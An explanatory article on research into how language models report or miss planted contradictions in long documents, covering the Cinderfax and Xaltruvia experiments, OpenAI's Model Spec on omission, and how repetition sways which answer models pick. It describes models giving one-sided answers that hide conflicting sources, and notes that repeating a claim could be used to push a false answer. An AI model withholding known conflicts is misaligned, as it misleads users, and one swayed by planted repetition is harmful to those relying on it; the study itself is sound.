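# How language models handle conflicting information in long documents

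## What it means to leave a contradiction unreported

People often use large language models to answer questions from documents, such as a long report they upload or a set of articles that a search system fetches. When two documents give incompatible answers to the same question, the models that researchers have tested usually state one answer and leave the other out.

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, took two real news articles and added to each an invented sentence about Cinderfax, a band that does not exist. John Delcroft is "the original lead vocalist of Cinderfax" in one article, while John Ashwren has that role in the other. The researchers then asked for the name of the original lead vocalist. Given pairs like this one, the twelve models they tested hardly ever mentioned both names, and in most cases they stated one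 of the two as plain fact.

Kurfalı and Östling call this behaviour "conflict blindness" in their talk of the same name, and define it as returning a single answer to incompatible evidence without making the conflict visible. The person who asked about Cinderfax and got "John Delcroft" cannot tell from that reply whether every article agrees.

A conflict, or contradiction, here means two statements in the supplied text that answer the same question differently and cannot both be true. Two articles that name different chief executives for a company may both be right, if the job changed hands between them. Two articles that name different original lead vocalists for a band are much less likely to both be right, because later lineup changes don't affect who was the original.

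### Context, retrieval and the needle test

The context is all the text a model receives when it is asked a question, including the documents, the question and any instructions from the application's developer. Models process this text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so the longest contexts Östling and Kurfalı used, at about 25,000 words, are about 33,000 tokens long.

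Developers put documents in the context because a model's own knowledge stops at the date its training ended, and training is too expensive to repeat whenever a fact changes, such as who runs a company. Kurfalı and Östling cite a reported cost of more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimate of about $490 million for Grok 4. The standard solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a collection of documents using the user's question, places the passages it finds in the context and has the model write an answer from them. The answer then depends on those passages, which can be outdated, duplicated, translated or planted by someone who wants to mislead.

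In 2023 Gregory Kamradt published the needle in a haystack test, which checks whether models can find things in long contexts. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long and mostly unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One well-known needle says that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The tester repeats the test with different text lengths and needle positions to see where retrieval starts to fail.

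A model can find a fact in a long document and still fail to use it. Kurfalı and Östling cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that models often use evidence in the middle of a context less well than evidence at either end. They also cite Du and colleagues (2025), who tested models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant evidence perfectly. It still fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, so distraction by other content cannot fully explain the decline.

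Kamradt's test no longer has a right answer when the needles contradict each other, since neither Delcroft nor Ashwren ever sang in Cinderfax. A researcher can still measure which name the model gives and whether it also mentions the other. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the original test and leave every contradiction in the haystack unreported.

### Registering, selecting and disclosing

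A model can do three separate things with the two sentences about Cinderfax. It may register the disagreement, meaning that something in its internal processing or written reasoning reflects that the two statements are incompatible. It may select an answer, Delcroft or Ashwren. And it may disclose the disagreement by telling the user that the sources differ.

Any of these can happen without the others. A model can select Delcroft without registering a conflict if the sentence about Ashwren has no effect on how it treats the sentence about Delcroft. It can register the conflict but return only one name, perhaps because the user asked for one. It can also disclose the conflict without selecting, by giving both names and leaving the choice to the user.

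A reply with only one name shows which name the model selected and that it did not disclose the conflict, but not whether it registered the conflict. The published wording sometimes blurs this distinction. Östling and Kurfalı write that even the best models they tested "consistently fail to detect conflicting information". But their scoring counts a conflict as identified when both names appear in the reply, so it measures disclosure. A model that registered both vocalists but named only one would get the same score as a model that registered only one. The researchers leave the mechanism to later work.

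Kurfalı and Östling set out three possibilities for that work to test:

- The model never represents the conflict internally.
- It represents the conflict at an early stage of processing and then loses it.
- It represents the conflict, but some other feature of the text, such as repetition, position or language, overrides it.

The remedy depends on which of these is true. If the model never represents the conflict, it needs help comparing passages. If it represents the conflict but this has no effect on the reply, better comparison would add little, and the effort should go into how the model uses that information.

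Some studies ask models to find contradictions, and the word "detection" is best kept for that task. Success at detection shows that a model can recognise an inconsistency when told to look for one. Östling and Kurfalı contrast this with "mundane" tasks such as looking up a name. A model may do well at detection and still disclose very few contradictions during mundane tasks.

### How this differs from hallucination and from memory conflict

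Hallucination here means giving an answer that nothing in the context supports. If a model had replied that the singer of Cinderfax was Paul McCartney, anyone could have searched the articles and found no evidence for it. The answer "John Delcroft" does have support in the articles, but the reply is still at fault because it leaves out the contradiction.

Kurfalı and Östling illustrate the problem with a story about a samurai found dead in a forest. A bandit, the samurai's wife, a woodcutter and the dead man, speaking through a medium, give incompatible accounts of what happened. A summary based only on the bandit's account could report it accurately, but would still mislead anyone who took it for a summary of all the evidence.

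An unreported contradiction is hard to catch with the usual safeguards. A common check on a RAG system is to look for a passage that supports each claim in an answer, and a one-sided answer passes. Citations do not help much either. A reader who follows the link from "John Delcroft" will find a news article containing that name, and will probably become more confident in the answer. To discover the problem, the reader would have to search documents the answer does not cite for evidence against it.

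A memory conflict is a disagreement between the context and what the model learned in training. In Kurfalı and Östling's example, the model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but a document in the context says it is Berlin. The document does not contradict itself. Researchers have tested whether models follow the text or their training in such cases, and have often found that they rely too heavily on their training. When two articles in the context conflict, the model can't resolve the conflict by following the text, because the text supports both claims.

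The Cinderfax test uses invented names to keep a model's prior knowledge from affecting how it handles a contradiction. Östling and Kurfalı had GPT-5 generate the names, then checked by web search that they were very rare or unused, so a model should not already know who sang in the band. If two real articles disagree about a country's population, however, the model probably learned some figure for it in training, and that figure may affect which article it chooses.

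### What a good answer would contain

A good answer about Cinderfax would say in one sentence that one article names the original lead vocalist as John Delcroft, another names John Ashwren, and nothing in the texts settles which is right. This ties each name to a source so that the user can check. When the evidence favours one version, because its source is newer or closer to the events, a good answer can give that version first and then mention the other. Not every discrepancy deserves a mention. If one article puts a crowd at 25,000 and another at "about 25,000", noting the difference would waste the reader's time.

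OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version is the most relevant to the experiments above, because it came out about six weeks before the date on GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model that Östling and Kurfalı tested. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI (2025) wants a model to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The model should be more explicit the greater the uncertainty and the more serious a mistake would be. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves of a reply in which the model searches the web and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 with its date and source. It disapproves of a reply that gives 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, because that figure is probably out of date.

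OpenAI also ranks possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. The ranking has a consequence for conflicting sources. Suppose that the model picks one of two names, and that this name is right with probability *p*. Let *g* be the benefit of leaving the hedge off a right answer, and *h* the harm of leaving it off a wrong one. Plain assertion is then the better policy only if

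*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *h*.

If the two sources are equally credible, *p* is one half, and the model should assert a name without a hedge only when *g* is larger than *h*. That might be the case in a pub quiz, but it would not be for the dose of a medicine, where an unflagged error can do far more harm than an unnecessary caveat. Telling the user about the contradiction also helps them more than an ordinary hedge such as "I think", because it gives them the other candidate answer.

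The honesty section of OpenAI's Model Spec goes further. It counts it as a lie of omission when a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The existence of a second vocalist is information of that kind, but the word "deliberately" makes the distinction between registering a conflict and disclosing it matter again. A model that registered the conflict and suppressed it would come close to breaking the rule, while one that never registered it has only read badly, and the user would see the same reply in both cases.

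Östling and Kurfalı ended their main prompt with "Answer with only the full name", to imitate a user who wants nothing else. One can argue that a model that returns a single name is just following this instruction. In some tests they left the instruction out, and models disclosed the contradiction more often, but most answers still did not mention it.

The strength of that defence depends on which of OpenAI's rules one applies. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI classes the advice on expressing uncertainty as a guideline, which cues in the conversation can override implicitly. A request for only a name could plausibly count as such a cue. The rule against lying, including by omission, is stronger, and only an explicit instruction can override it. A user who asks for only a name is asking for brevity, which doesn't amount to asking the model to conceal a disagreement.

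One of OpenAI's examples suggests a way to satisfy both demands. A developer asks for a translation of some Python code and wants only valid JavaScript in return. The approved reply opens with a code comment saying that the code is meant to run in Node.js, one of several environments for JavaScript. The comment keeps to the format while revealing an assumption the developer might need to know about. A names-only reply has no room for comments, but "John Delcroft or John Ashwren" would depart only slightly from the instruction.

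OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is arguably relevant because a question about "the" original vocalist presupposes that the documents agree on one. In October 2026 the company reorganised the whole document around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old, and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give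 little guidance on difficult cases. A question that asks only for names when the sources disagree is one such difficult case.

In March 2026, OpenAI described the Model Spec as partly a target and said it was not claiming that its models already follow it perfectly. In the meantime, developers can ask the model to list any conflicting values and their sources in a second field, since software that expects a single name will break if it receives a sentence of explanation instead.

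## How often models report a planted contradiction, from 1,000 to 25,000 words

The Cinderfax articles come from an experiment in which 12 models each answered 2,400 questions about conflicting news articles, once with about 1,000 words of context and once with about 25,000. The models gave both conflicting names in 85 of 28,800 answers at the shorter length and in 27 at the longer one. Those figures come from the names-only prompt, which ends with an instruction to answer with only the full name. Without that instruction, the newest model in the experiment gave both names in more than a third of its answers, up from almost none.

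### How the Cinderfax experiment works

Östling and Kurfalı built each haystack from up to 34 articles from Wikinews, ProPublica and Democracy Now!, and translated the English originals into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish with Google Translate. They put the invented sentences only into Wikinews articles, because Wikinews's licence lets others rewrite the text.

The four questions ask for the original lead vocalist of a band, the editor of a newspaper, the chief executive of a company and the chairman of an organisation. For each question, the researchers wrote two sentences and chose two real articles that suited them. In one sentence, for example, a Cinderfax vocalist praises the picture on an album cover, and the researchers put it in an article that already discusses that cover. The planted sentences therefore stand out much less than a remark about sandwiches in San Francisco does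 in an unrelated essay.

Three invented surnames give six ordered pairs of different names. Combining these with four questions, ten pairs of languages and two ways to assign the languages to the articles gives 4 × 6 × 10 × 2 = 480 conflicting haystacks. The researchers asked about each one in all five languages, which gives 2,400 answers per model at each length. Another 120 haystacks use a single language and add 600 answers.

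Some of the models can reason in writing before they answer. Östling and Kurfalı set these to the lowest effort available, arguing that people usually spend little computing power on looking things up. They warn that their findings may not hold for the best models at maximum effort.

A program then searched each answer for the two names and scored it as "both", "one" or "none", with "both" counted as disclosure. The program would miss an answer that said the articles disagree without naming anyone, but the researchers found no such answers when they read outputs by hand. An answer that listed both names as if the band had had two original singers would score "both" even though it hides the disagreement, so it's safer to treat the "both" counts as an upper limit on disclosure.

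Only the question about the vocalist contains the word "original", so in the other three a change of personnel could explain why the two articles disagree. But the codes that identify the Wikinews articles look like dates, and if they are, there was little time for a handover. The two articles about the chairman would be one day apart. The two about the chief executive would be eight days apart, and the later one calls the man it names the "long-time CEO". The two about the editor would be 24 days apart, so a handover is a little more plausible there, but a user who asks who edits the paper would still want to know that the articles name two people.

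### Results with the names-only prompt

The table shows the results for eight of the models and for all 12 together. Each model gave 2,400 answers at each length. The answers not shown contained exactly one of the two names.

| Model | Both names, 1,000 words | Neither name, 1,000 words | Both names, 25,000 words | Neither name, 25,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
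| GPT-5-nano | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 14 | 0 | 0 | 178 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 22 | 0 | 676 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 49 | 0 | 41 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0 | 28 | 0 | 1,061 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 32 | 0 | 1,316 |
| All 12 models (28,800 answers) | 85 | 255 | 27 | 4,378 |

As the text grew from 1,000 to 25,000 words, the share of answers containing exactly one name fell from 98.8% to 84.7%, while the share containing neither name rose from 0.9% to 15.2%. The share that reported the contradiction was already low and fell from 0.3% to 0.1%. Longer text therefore mainly made models more likely to miss both planted sentences.

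The extra failures are concentrated in four small models. Yi-1.5-9B, Mistral-Nemo, Gemma-3-4B and GLM-4-9B, each with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer, produced 3,826 of the 4,378 answers with neither name. The longest haystacks, at about 33,000 tokens, may also have exceeded Yi's input limit, which is given as "32K" tokens in the full name of the version tested. The three OpenAI models missed both names only 8 times in 7,200 answers.

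I would not read much into the changes in disclosure for single models, such as GPT-5.2's rise from 0 to 13.

The 2,400 answers come from only four questions and three surnames, so one or two unusual combinations could produce a handful of answers with both names. Disclosure was also low in the single-language haystacks, so mixing languages doesn't explain it. In those haystacks, both names appeared in 45 of 7,200 answers at 1,000 words and in 23 of 7,200 at 25,000, while answers with neither name rose from 98 to 1,147.

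A rough calculation helps distinguish models that found both sentences but reported one from models that found only one. If a model misses each planted sentence independently with probability *m*, it misses both with probability *m*², which is the share of answers with neither name, and finds both with probability (1 − *m*)².

For Yi at 25,000 words, *m*² is 1,316/2,400, so *m* is about 0.74 and the model would find both sentences only 7% of the time. Most of its one-name answers could be ordinary retrieval failures. For GPT-5.2, *m*² is 2/2,400, so *m* is about 0.03 and the model would find both sentences 94% of the time. Misses are probably not fully independent, but the difference between the two models is too large for that to matter much.

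As a control, Östling and Kurfalı also made haystacks in which the two sentences agree on the name. At 25,000 words, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano each gave the right name in all 300 attempts. These models can evidently find a planted name in a long text, so poor retrieval does not explain why they leave out the second name when the sentences conflict.

The researchers also ran the experiment at 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 words, according to Kurfalı and Östling's talk, but they published disclosure counts only for the shortest and longest haystacks. Both counts are close to zero, so the counts for the lengths in between are probably similar under this prompt.

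### What happens without the names-only instruction

Östling and Kurfalı removed the names-only sentence and repeated part of the experiment with two models to test the objection that the models were only following instructions. The table compares this open prompt with the names-only prompt. Each figure is the number of answers, out of 3,000, that contained both names.

| Model and length | Names-only prompt | Open prompt |
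|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 | 1,113 |
| GPT-5.2, 25,000 words | 23 | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, 1,000 words | 1 | 367 |
| GPT-5-nano, 25,000 words | 0 | 12 |

Much of the objection is correct. At 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 37% of its answers to the open prompt, but in less than 0.1% of its answers to the names-only prompt. The near-zero rates in the main experiment therefore reflect the instruction as much as the models, and they don't measure how often models disclose conflicts in general.

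But the instruction cannot explain the other 63% of answers (1,887 of 3,000), in which GPT-5.2 gave one name even though nothing in the prompt discouraged it from giving two. These were also the easiest conditions in the experiment. The articles in the longest haystacks average a little over 700 words, so a 1,000-word haystack probably holds little besides the two articles with the planted sentences.

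The counts fit two plausible explanations for why removing one sentence made such a difference. The model may detect the conflict under both prompts but leave it out when the user asks only for a name. Or writing a longer reply may help the model detect the conflict, because each token it writes becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next. With reasoning effort at its lowest, a reply of several sentences may be the only place where the model can compare the two articles.

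The open prompt also gives the only direct evidence of how length affects disclosure when the answer format doesn't limit it. GPT-5-nano gave both names in 12.2% of its answers at 1,000 words and in 0.4% at 25,000. The number of answers with neither name rose only from 1 to 16, so it still found at least one name almost every time. By the same rough calculation as before, it would have found both sentences in about 86% of the long haystacks, so failed retrieval is too rare to explain why nearly all of its disclosures disappeared.

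That is a large effect, but it comes from one small model. Östling and Kurfalı give no open-prompt figure for GPT-5.2 at 25,000 words, and say that the amount of computation required kept them from exploring prompts further. GPT-5.2's results with the names-only prompt don't help predict that figure, since disclosure there rose slightly with length, from 2 answers to 23. Its 37% rate with the open prompt might mostly hold in a long context or fall nearly to zero.

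### Whether length alone is to blame

To report a contradiction, a model has to find two sentences and notice that they answer the same question differently. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studied the gap between finding information and using it. Although none of its tests involved conflicting facts, its results suggest how a model like GPT-5-nano could keep finding names but stop comparing them.

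They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into the evidence and the question, and put up to about 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. To measure retrieval, they asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. In a separate run, they asked it to solve the problem.

At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied the text perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on those questions was 24.2% lower than with the short version. On a task that only required adding three numbers from a list, its accuracy fell 59 points from 96% within the first 7,000 tokens, while its retrieval score fell 8 points.

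The decline persisted when Du and colleagues used blank space instead of essays. In one example, *x*1 is 100, *x*2 equals *x*1 and *x*3 is *x*2 + 46. The model correctly answers that *x*3 is 146. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, it repeats all three facts but then answers that it cannot work out *x*3. Performance also fell when the blank space came before the evidence, leaving the evidence right next to the question. It fell again when the researchers hid the filler from the model but kept the gap in the token numbering. In that last test, the two open models lost between 7.9 and 50 points at 30,000 tokens, depending on the task.

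Larger commercial models' scores fell less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's score did not drop on the addition task, and it dropped 1 point on the multiple-choice questions and 7 points on school mathematics. This is one more reason not to assume that GPT-5.2 would report contradictions less often in longer documents, as GPT-5-nano did.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length itself lowers accuracy, at least for retrieval. Liu put a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a context and asked for the code at the end. With neutral filler (random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence), four of the five small models tested stayed at least 97% accurate up to 4,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Liu tested at the longest lengths, stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was other statements about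 secret codes, its accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and beyond.

Liu's explanation starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. Each token gets a score *s*, and the share of attention that goes to the evidence is

*a* = exp(*s*ₑ) / (exp(*s*ₑ) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)),

where *s*ₑ is the score of the evidence and the sum runs over everything else in the context. A thousand irrelevant tokens with low scores add little to the sum. One sentence that closely resembles the evidence can have nearly the same score, and cut the share in half. Across 126,473 trials, a measure based on this share explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in how badly the models did, depending on the model. The length of the context explained between 2% and 8%.

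Most of the harm came from contradictions, statements that gave a different code for the same river. At up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97% or higher without such a statement and between 25% and 52% with at least one. However, Liu counts only one of the conflicting codes as correct, and nothing in the text marks which one. With two codes for the same river, a perfect reader who had to pick one would be right half the time. A large part of the measured loss would therefore remain however well the model read.

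Liu's criticism of the masking test is more persuasive. Hiding the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler did not lower it when left visible. Hidden text leaves a gap in the token numbering that never occurs in training, and the gap itself seems to reduce accuracy. Blank space may also be a poor substitute for neutral text. On multiple-choice questions, about 4,000 tokens of spaces lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, but the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

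The two papers are compatible if length affects finding a fact and using it differently, and Liu allows for this. Neither paper explains what happened to GPT-5-nano. Going from 1,000 to 25,000 words adds tokens, puts more text between the two conflicting sentences and brings in dozens of other articles, many of which presumably mention other executives and chairmen. Any of these changes could make a model less likely to connect the two names. An experiment that padded the two articles with neutral text, and separately varied the distance between them, could separate these causes.

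### An earlier experiment with three answers

The Stockholm researchers had already used an open prompt in an earlier experiment, *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2025). They put three incompatible statements into 5,000 words of Wikipedia text, or about 7,000 tokens. One of the questions was "What is the capital of Xaltruvia?", and the text gave the answer as Fyrundell in one place, Zequarith in another and Dralveth in a third. The other two questions asked which treaty ended a conflict and which genus Xaltruvia belongs to, with the same three invented words as answers. The prompt contained only the text, the question and the word "Answer:".

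The researchers tested 1,764 configurations, varying how often each statement appeared (once, twice or five times), the order of the statements, their position in the text and whether the surrounding article was related to the question. They sorted the answers into three types. A "single" answer mentions one of the three words, and a "mixed" answer offers more than one as plausible. In a "refused" answer, the model declines, expresses uncertainty or says that the information is not available.

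| Model | Mixed | Refused | Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.7% | 0.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.6% | 5.8% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2% | 13.2% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.2% | 0.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.6% | 9.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.7% | 0% | 88.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.3% | 0.2% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.4% | 0.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3.0% | 0% | 97.0% |
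| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 1.1% | 98.2% |
| Average | 14.2% | 3.1% | 82.6% |

On average, between 14% and 17% of answers gave the user some sign of a problem. The range depends on how one counts refusals, because that label covers both answers that fail to find the information ("the text does not say") and answers that report the contradiction ("the text is inconsistent").

These rates are far above those for the names-only prompt, and the 12% that GPT-5-nano reached with an open prompt and a short context is in line with them. The two experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest that small models report a planted contradiction in perhaps one answer in eight when the answer format is unrestricted. The share of mixed answers varies widely between models, from under 1% for Gemma-2-9B to over 30% for Llama-3.3-70B.

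Larger models seem to report contradictions more often. In each of the three open families, the largest model gave mixed answers most often, although the trend within the Llama family is uneven. With the open prompt, GPT-5.2 disclosed the contradiction about three times as often as GPT-5-nano. The experiment cannot show whether larger models' performance also declines less as texts get longer, because all the Xaltruvia texts were 5,000 words long.

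### Why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 noticed the conflict

The table omits two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Kurfalı and Östling first tried on 50 haystacks. They report that both models "consistently detected the presence of contradictory information" and typically refused to commit to one answer. Because this behaviour was so consistent and their budget was limited, they left both models out of the full experiment.

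This is hard to reconcile with the results for GPT-5.2, a later model from the same company, which named only one person in 63% of its answers to the open prompt and in nearly all of its answers to the names-only prompt. The researchers don't say exactly how many of the 50 haystacks the older models flagged as containing a conflict, but if it was nearly all of them, chance alone could not explain the difference.

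The names-only instruction is part of the reason, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never received it. That leaves the difference between "consistently" and 37%, for which the design of the two experiments offers several candidates:

- The Xaltruvia texts contain three incompatible answers instead of two, and often repeat them. If one statement appears five times, another twice and the third once, the model has eight chances to run into the problem.
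- In some layouts the conflicting statements follow each other directly. A reader who sees three different capitals in consecutive sentences can hardly miss it. The 50 trial haystacks were the first 50, and if the researchers generated the configurations in a fixed order, many of them may have shared a layout.
- A sentence about the capital of Xaltruvia looks out of place in an article about Formula One. The Cinderfax sentences go into articles on a fitting subject, and most of the haystacks also mix two languages.
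- A country normally has one capital, whereas a model might assume that a newspaper has changed its editor and report only one of them.

The models may also differ. GPT-5.2 ran at its lowest reasoning effort, and OpenAI may have trained it to give shorter and more direct answers than its predecessors. Text length probably doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 got the shorter text, 1,000 words rather than 5,000.

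Running GPT-5.2 on the Xaltruvia texts and GPT-4o on the Cinderfax articles would decide between these explanations, but nobody has published that comparison. It would be cheap, since Kurfalı and Östling spent about $3 on all the OpenAI models in their 2025 experiment. Until someone does it, the trial with 50 haystacks is a good reason not to say that all language models overlook contradictions, because some large models have reported them reliably under conditions that made them easy to see.

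### Tests on newer models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of either experiment on a model newer than GPT-5.2. A few studies from autumn 2026 are similar, but each measures something else.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6-27B. They gave each model a document that contradicted something it had been shown to know, and asked for an answer with a justification of two to four sentences. Roughly a third of the responses flagged the conflict, with GPT-5.4 doing so most often. This overall rate is close to GPT-5.2's 37%, but the resemblance may be a coincidence. In these memory conflicts, the model's own knowledge gives it a reason to think the document is wrong, which it lacks when it reads about two invented vocalists. Luo and colleagues also varied the subject,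 the format of the document and the stakes of the task, but not the length of the context.

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave the model two documents that contradict each other and told it to describe any disagreement before answering. Their main model, a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen, acknowledged the conflict in only 35.3% of 1,500 cases. Results from such a small model are weak evidence of how the best current systems would perform.

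*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included larger models such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored whether a model reached the right conclusion from conflicting evidence, or how evenly its summary drew on the different sources. These scores don't measure how often models report a contradiction, because a model can reach the right conclusion without telling the user that another source disagreed.

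Kurfalı and Östling said in June 2026 that they plan a broader benchmark that will vary the number of conflicting statements, the length of the context, repetition, position, language and the credibility of the sources. The most useful single addition would be a much smaller test of GPT-5.2 or one of its successors, using the open prompt at 25,000 words.

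## Which of the conflicting answers the model gives

When a model gives only one of several conflicting answers, its choice follows patterns, most of which have little to do with which answer is more likely to be true. Repeating a statement makes models more likely to pick it, even when the repetition is only a copy. The position of a statement, the spelling of an invented name and the language of an article can also change the answer.

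### How much repetition helps

To measure the effect of repetition in the Xaltruvia experiment, Kurfalı and Östling calculated the probability each of the eight open models assigned to each of the three rival answers, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. They then used conditional logistic regression to estimate how much each feature of a statement affects that choice.

The estimates are odds ratios. To read one, give each answer a weight *w*, so that the model picks answer 1 with probability

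*p*₁ = *w*₁ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃).

If nothing favours any of the three answers, each has a weight of 1 and a 33% share. An odds ratio is the number by which a feature multiplies an answer's weight, so a ratio of 1 leaves the weight unchanged and a ratio below 1 reduces it. For Qwen2.5-7B, stating an answer five times instead of once has an odds ratio of 5.64. This raises the repeated answer's share to 5.64 / (5.64 + 1 + 1), or about 74%, and lowers each rival's share to 13%.

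The table shows the odds ratios for repetition and, in brackets, the share of a repeated answer if all three start equal.

| Model | Stated twice | Stated five times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.86 (90%) | 21.19 (91%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.04 (72%) | 5.64 (74%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.48 (84%) | 8.00 (80%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.83 (88%) | 25.89 (93%) |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.33 (62%) | 7.66 (79%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.79 (74%) | 12.29 (86%) |
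| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.42 (93%) | 63.05 (97%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.63 (64%) | 2.34 (54%) |

Repeating an answer made every model more likely to give it, and most of the increase came from the second mention. Someone who wants a model to give a false answer may therefore need only one extra copy of it.

These ratios apply to one reference layout, in which the three statements appear one after another at the start of an article on an unrelated subject, with the repeated statement first. Other layouts multiply them by a further ratio. Llama-3.1-8B's 63.05 falls to about 20 when the statements are a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the text. Gemma-2-27B's 7.66 falls to about 1.4 when they are near the end, 5% of the document apart, so repetition hardly matters there.

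The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. When Kurfalı and Östling analysed written answers that named a single word, Llama-3.3-70B's ratio for five mentions was 138 instead of 2.34. Its low figure in the table is therefore weak evidence that larger models resist repetition. On average, the written answer matched the most probable one only 68% of the time. Two small OpenAI models, for which only written answers were available, also favoured an answer stated five times, with ratios of 28 for GPT-4o-mini and 10 for GPT-4.1-nano.

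### Copies, independent sources and credibility

It is reasonable to give some weight to repetition if the repeated claims come from independent sources. Suppose that there are two possible answers and that each source is right with probability *r*. If two independent sources support one answer and a third supports the other, the odds in favour of the majority are *r* / (1 − *r*), or 4 to 1 when *r* is 0.8. If the second source copied the first, it should carry no extra weight, and the odds are even.

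Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found nearly the opposite in 13 open models. They made pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organisations that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and asked each model to choose between the two values. The researchers first showed the tables without sources, then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities. They used every pair in both orders so that a preference for the first table would not distort the results.

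Without repetition, the models' choices were fairly sensible. Eleven of the 13 favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

The researchers then set one table from a government agency against social media support in three forms:

- When the same user's table appeared twice, every model favoured the user's version. The average shift was 30 points.
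- When two different users each had an identical table, the average shift was 34 points.
- When one table named both users in its heading, the shift was only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government agency.

Repeating the same text thus influenced the model's answer far more than adding a second source did. Anyone who can publish the same claim on several pages could exploit this weakness.

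Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a related effect with real web pages on 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Naphade gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers. Paraphrases of one document changed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answer in 75.6% of cases, while distinct documents changed it in 63.7%. Paraphrases also changed the other three models' answers more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points. However, when Gemini did change its answer, it took an average of 2.2 paraphrases but only 1.4 distinct documents.

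The way a retrieval system divides a text can affect which answer a model gives. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words from one document either as one record or as four. Splitting the words into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered their answer's probability by 9 to 32 points. The effect went in the same direction when both versions had the same number of slots and the same length. Developers who choose how to divide documents therefore also affect how much each one counts, perhaps without knowing it.

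Telling models to judge the credibility of sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect in Schuster and colleagues' tests, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a specific task, worked better. The researchers used two versions of Gemma-3-4B: a fixed "teacher" and a "student" that they trained to minimise

*L* = 0.2 × *D*(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher, student with repetition).

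Here *D* measures how far the student's answer probabilities differ from the teacher's. The teacher always receives each table only once. The first term keeps the student's ranking of sources close to the original, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

The researchers trained the model on newspapers and individuals as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, which were absent from the training. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, when one table had a government source and the other had none. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. When government agencies competed with social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78%.

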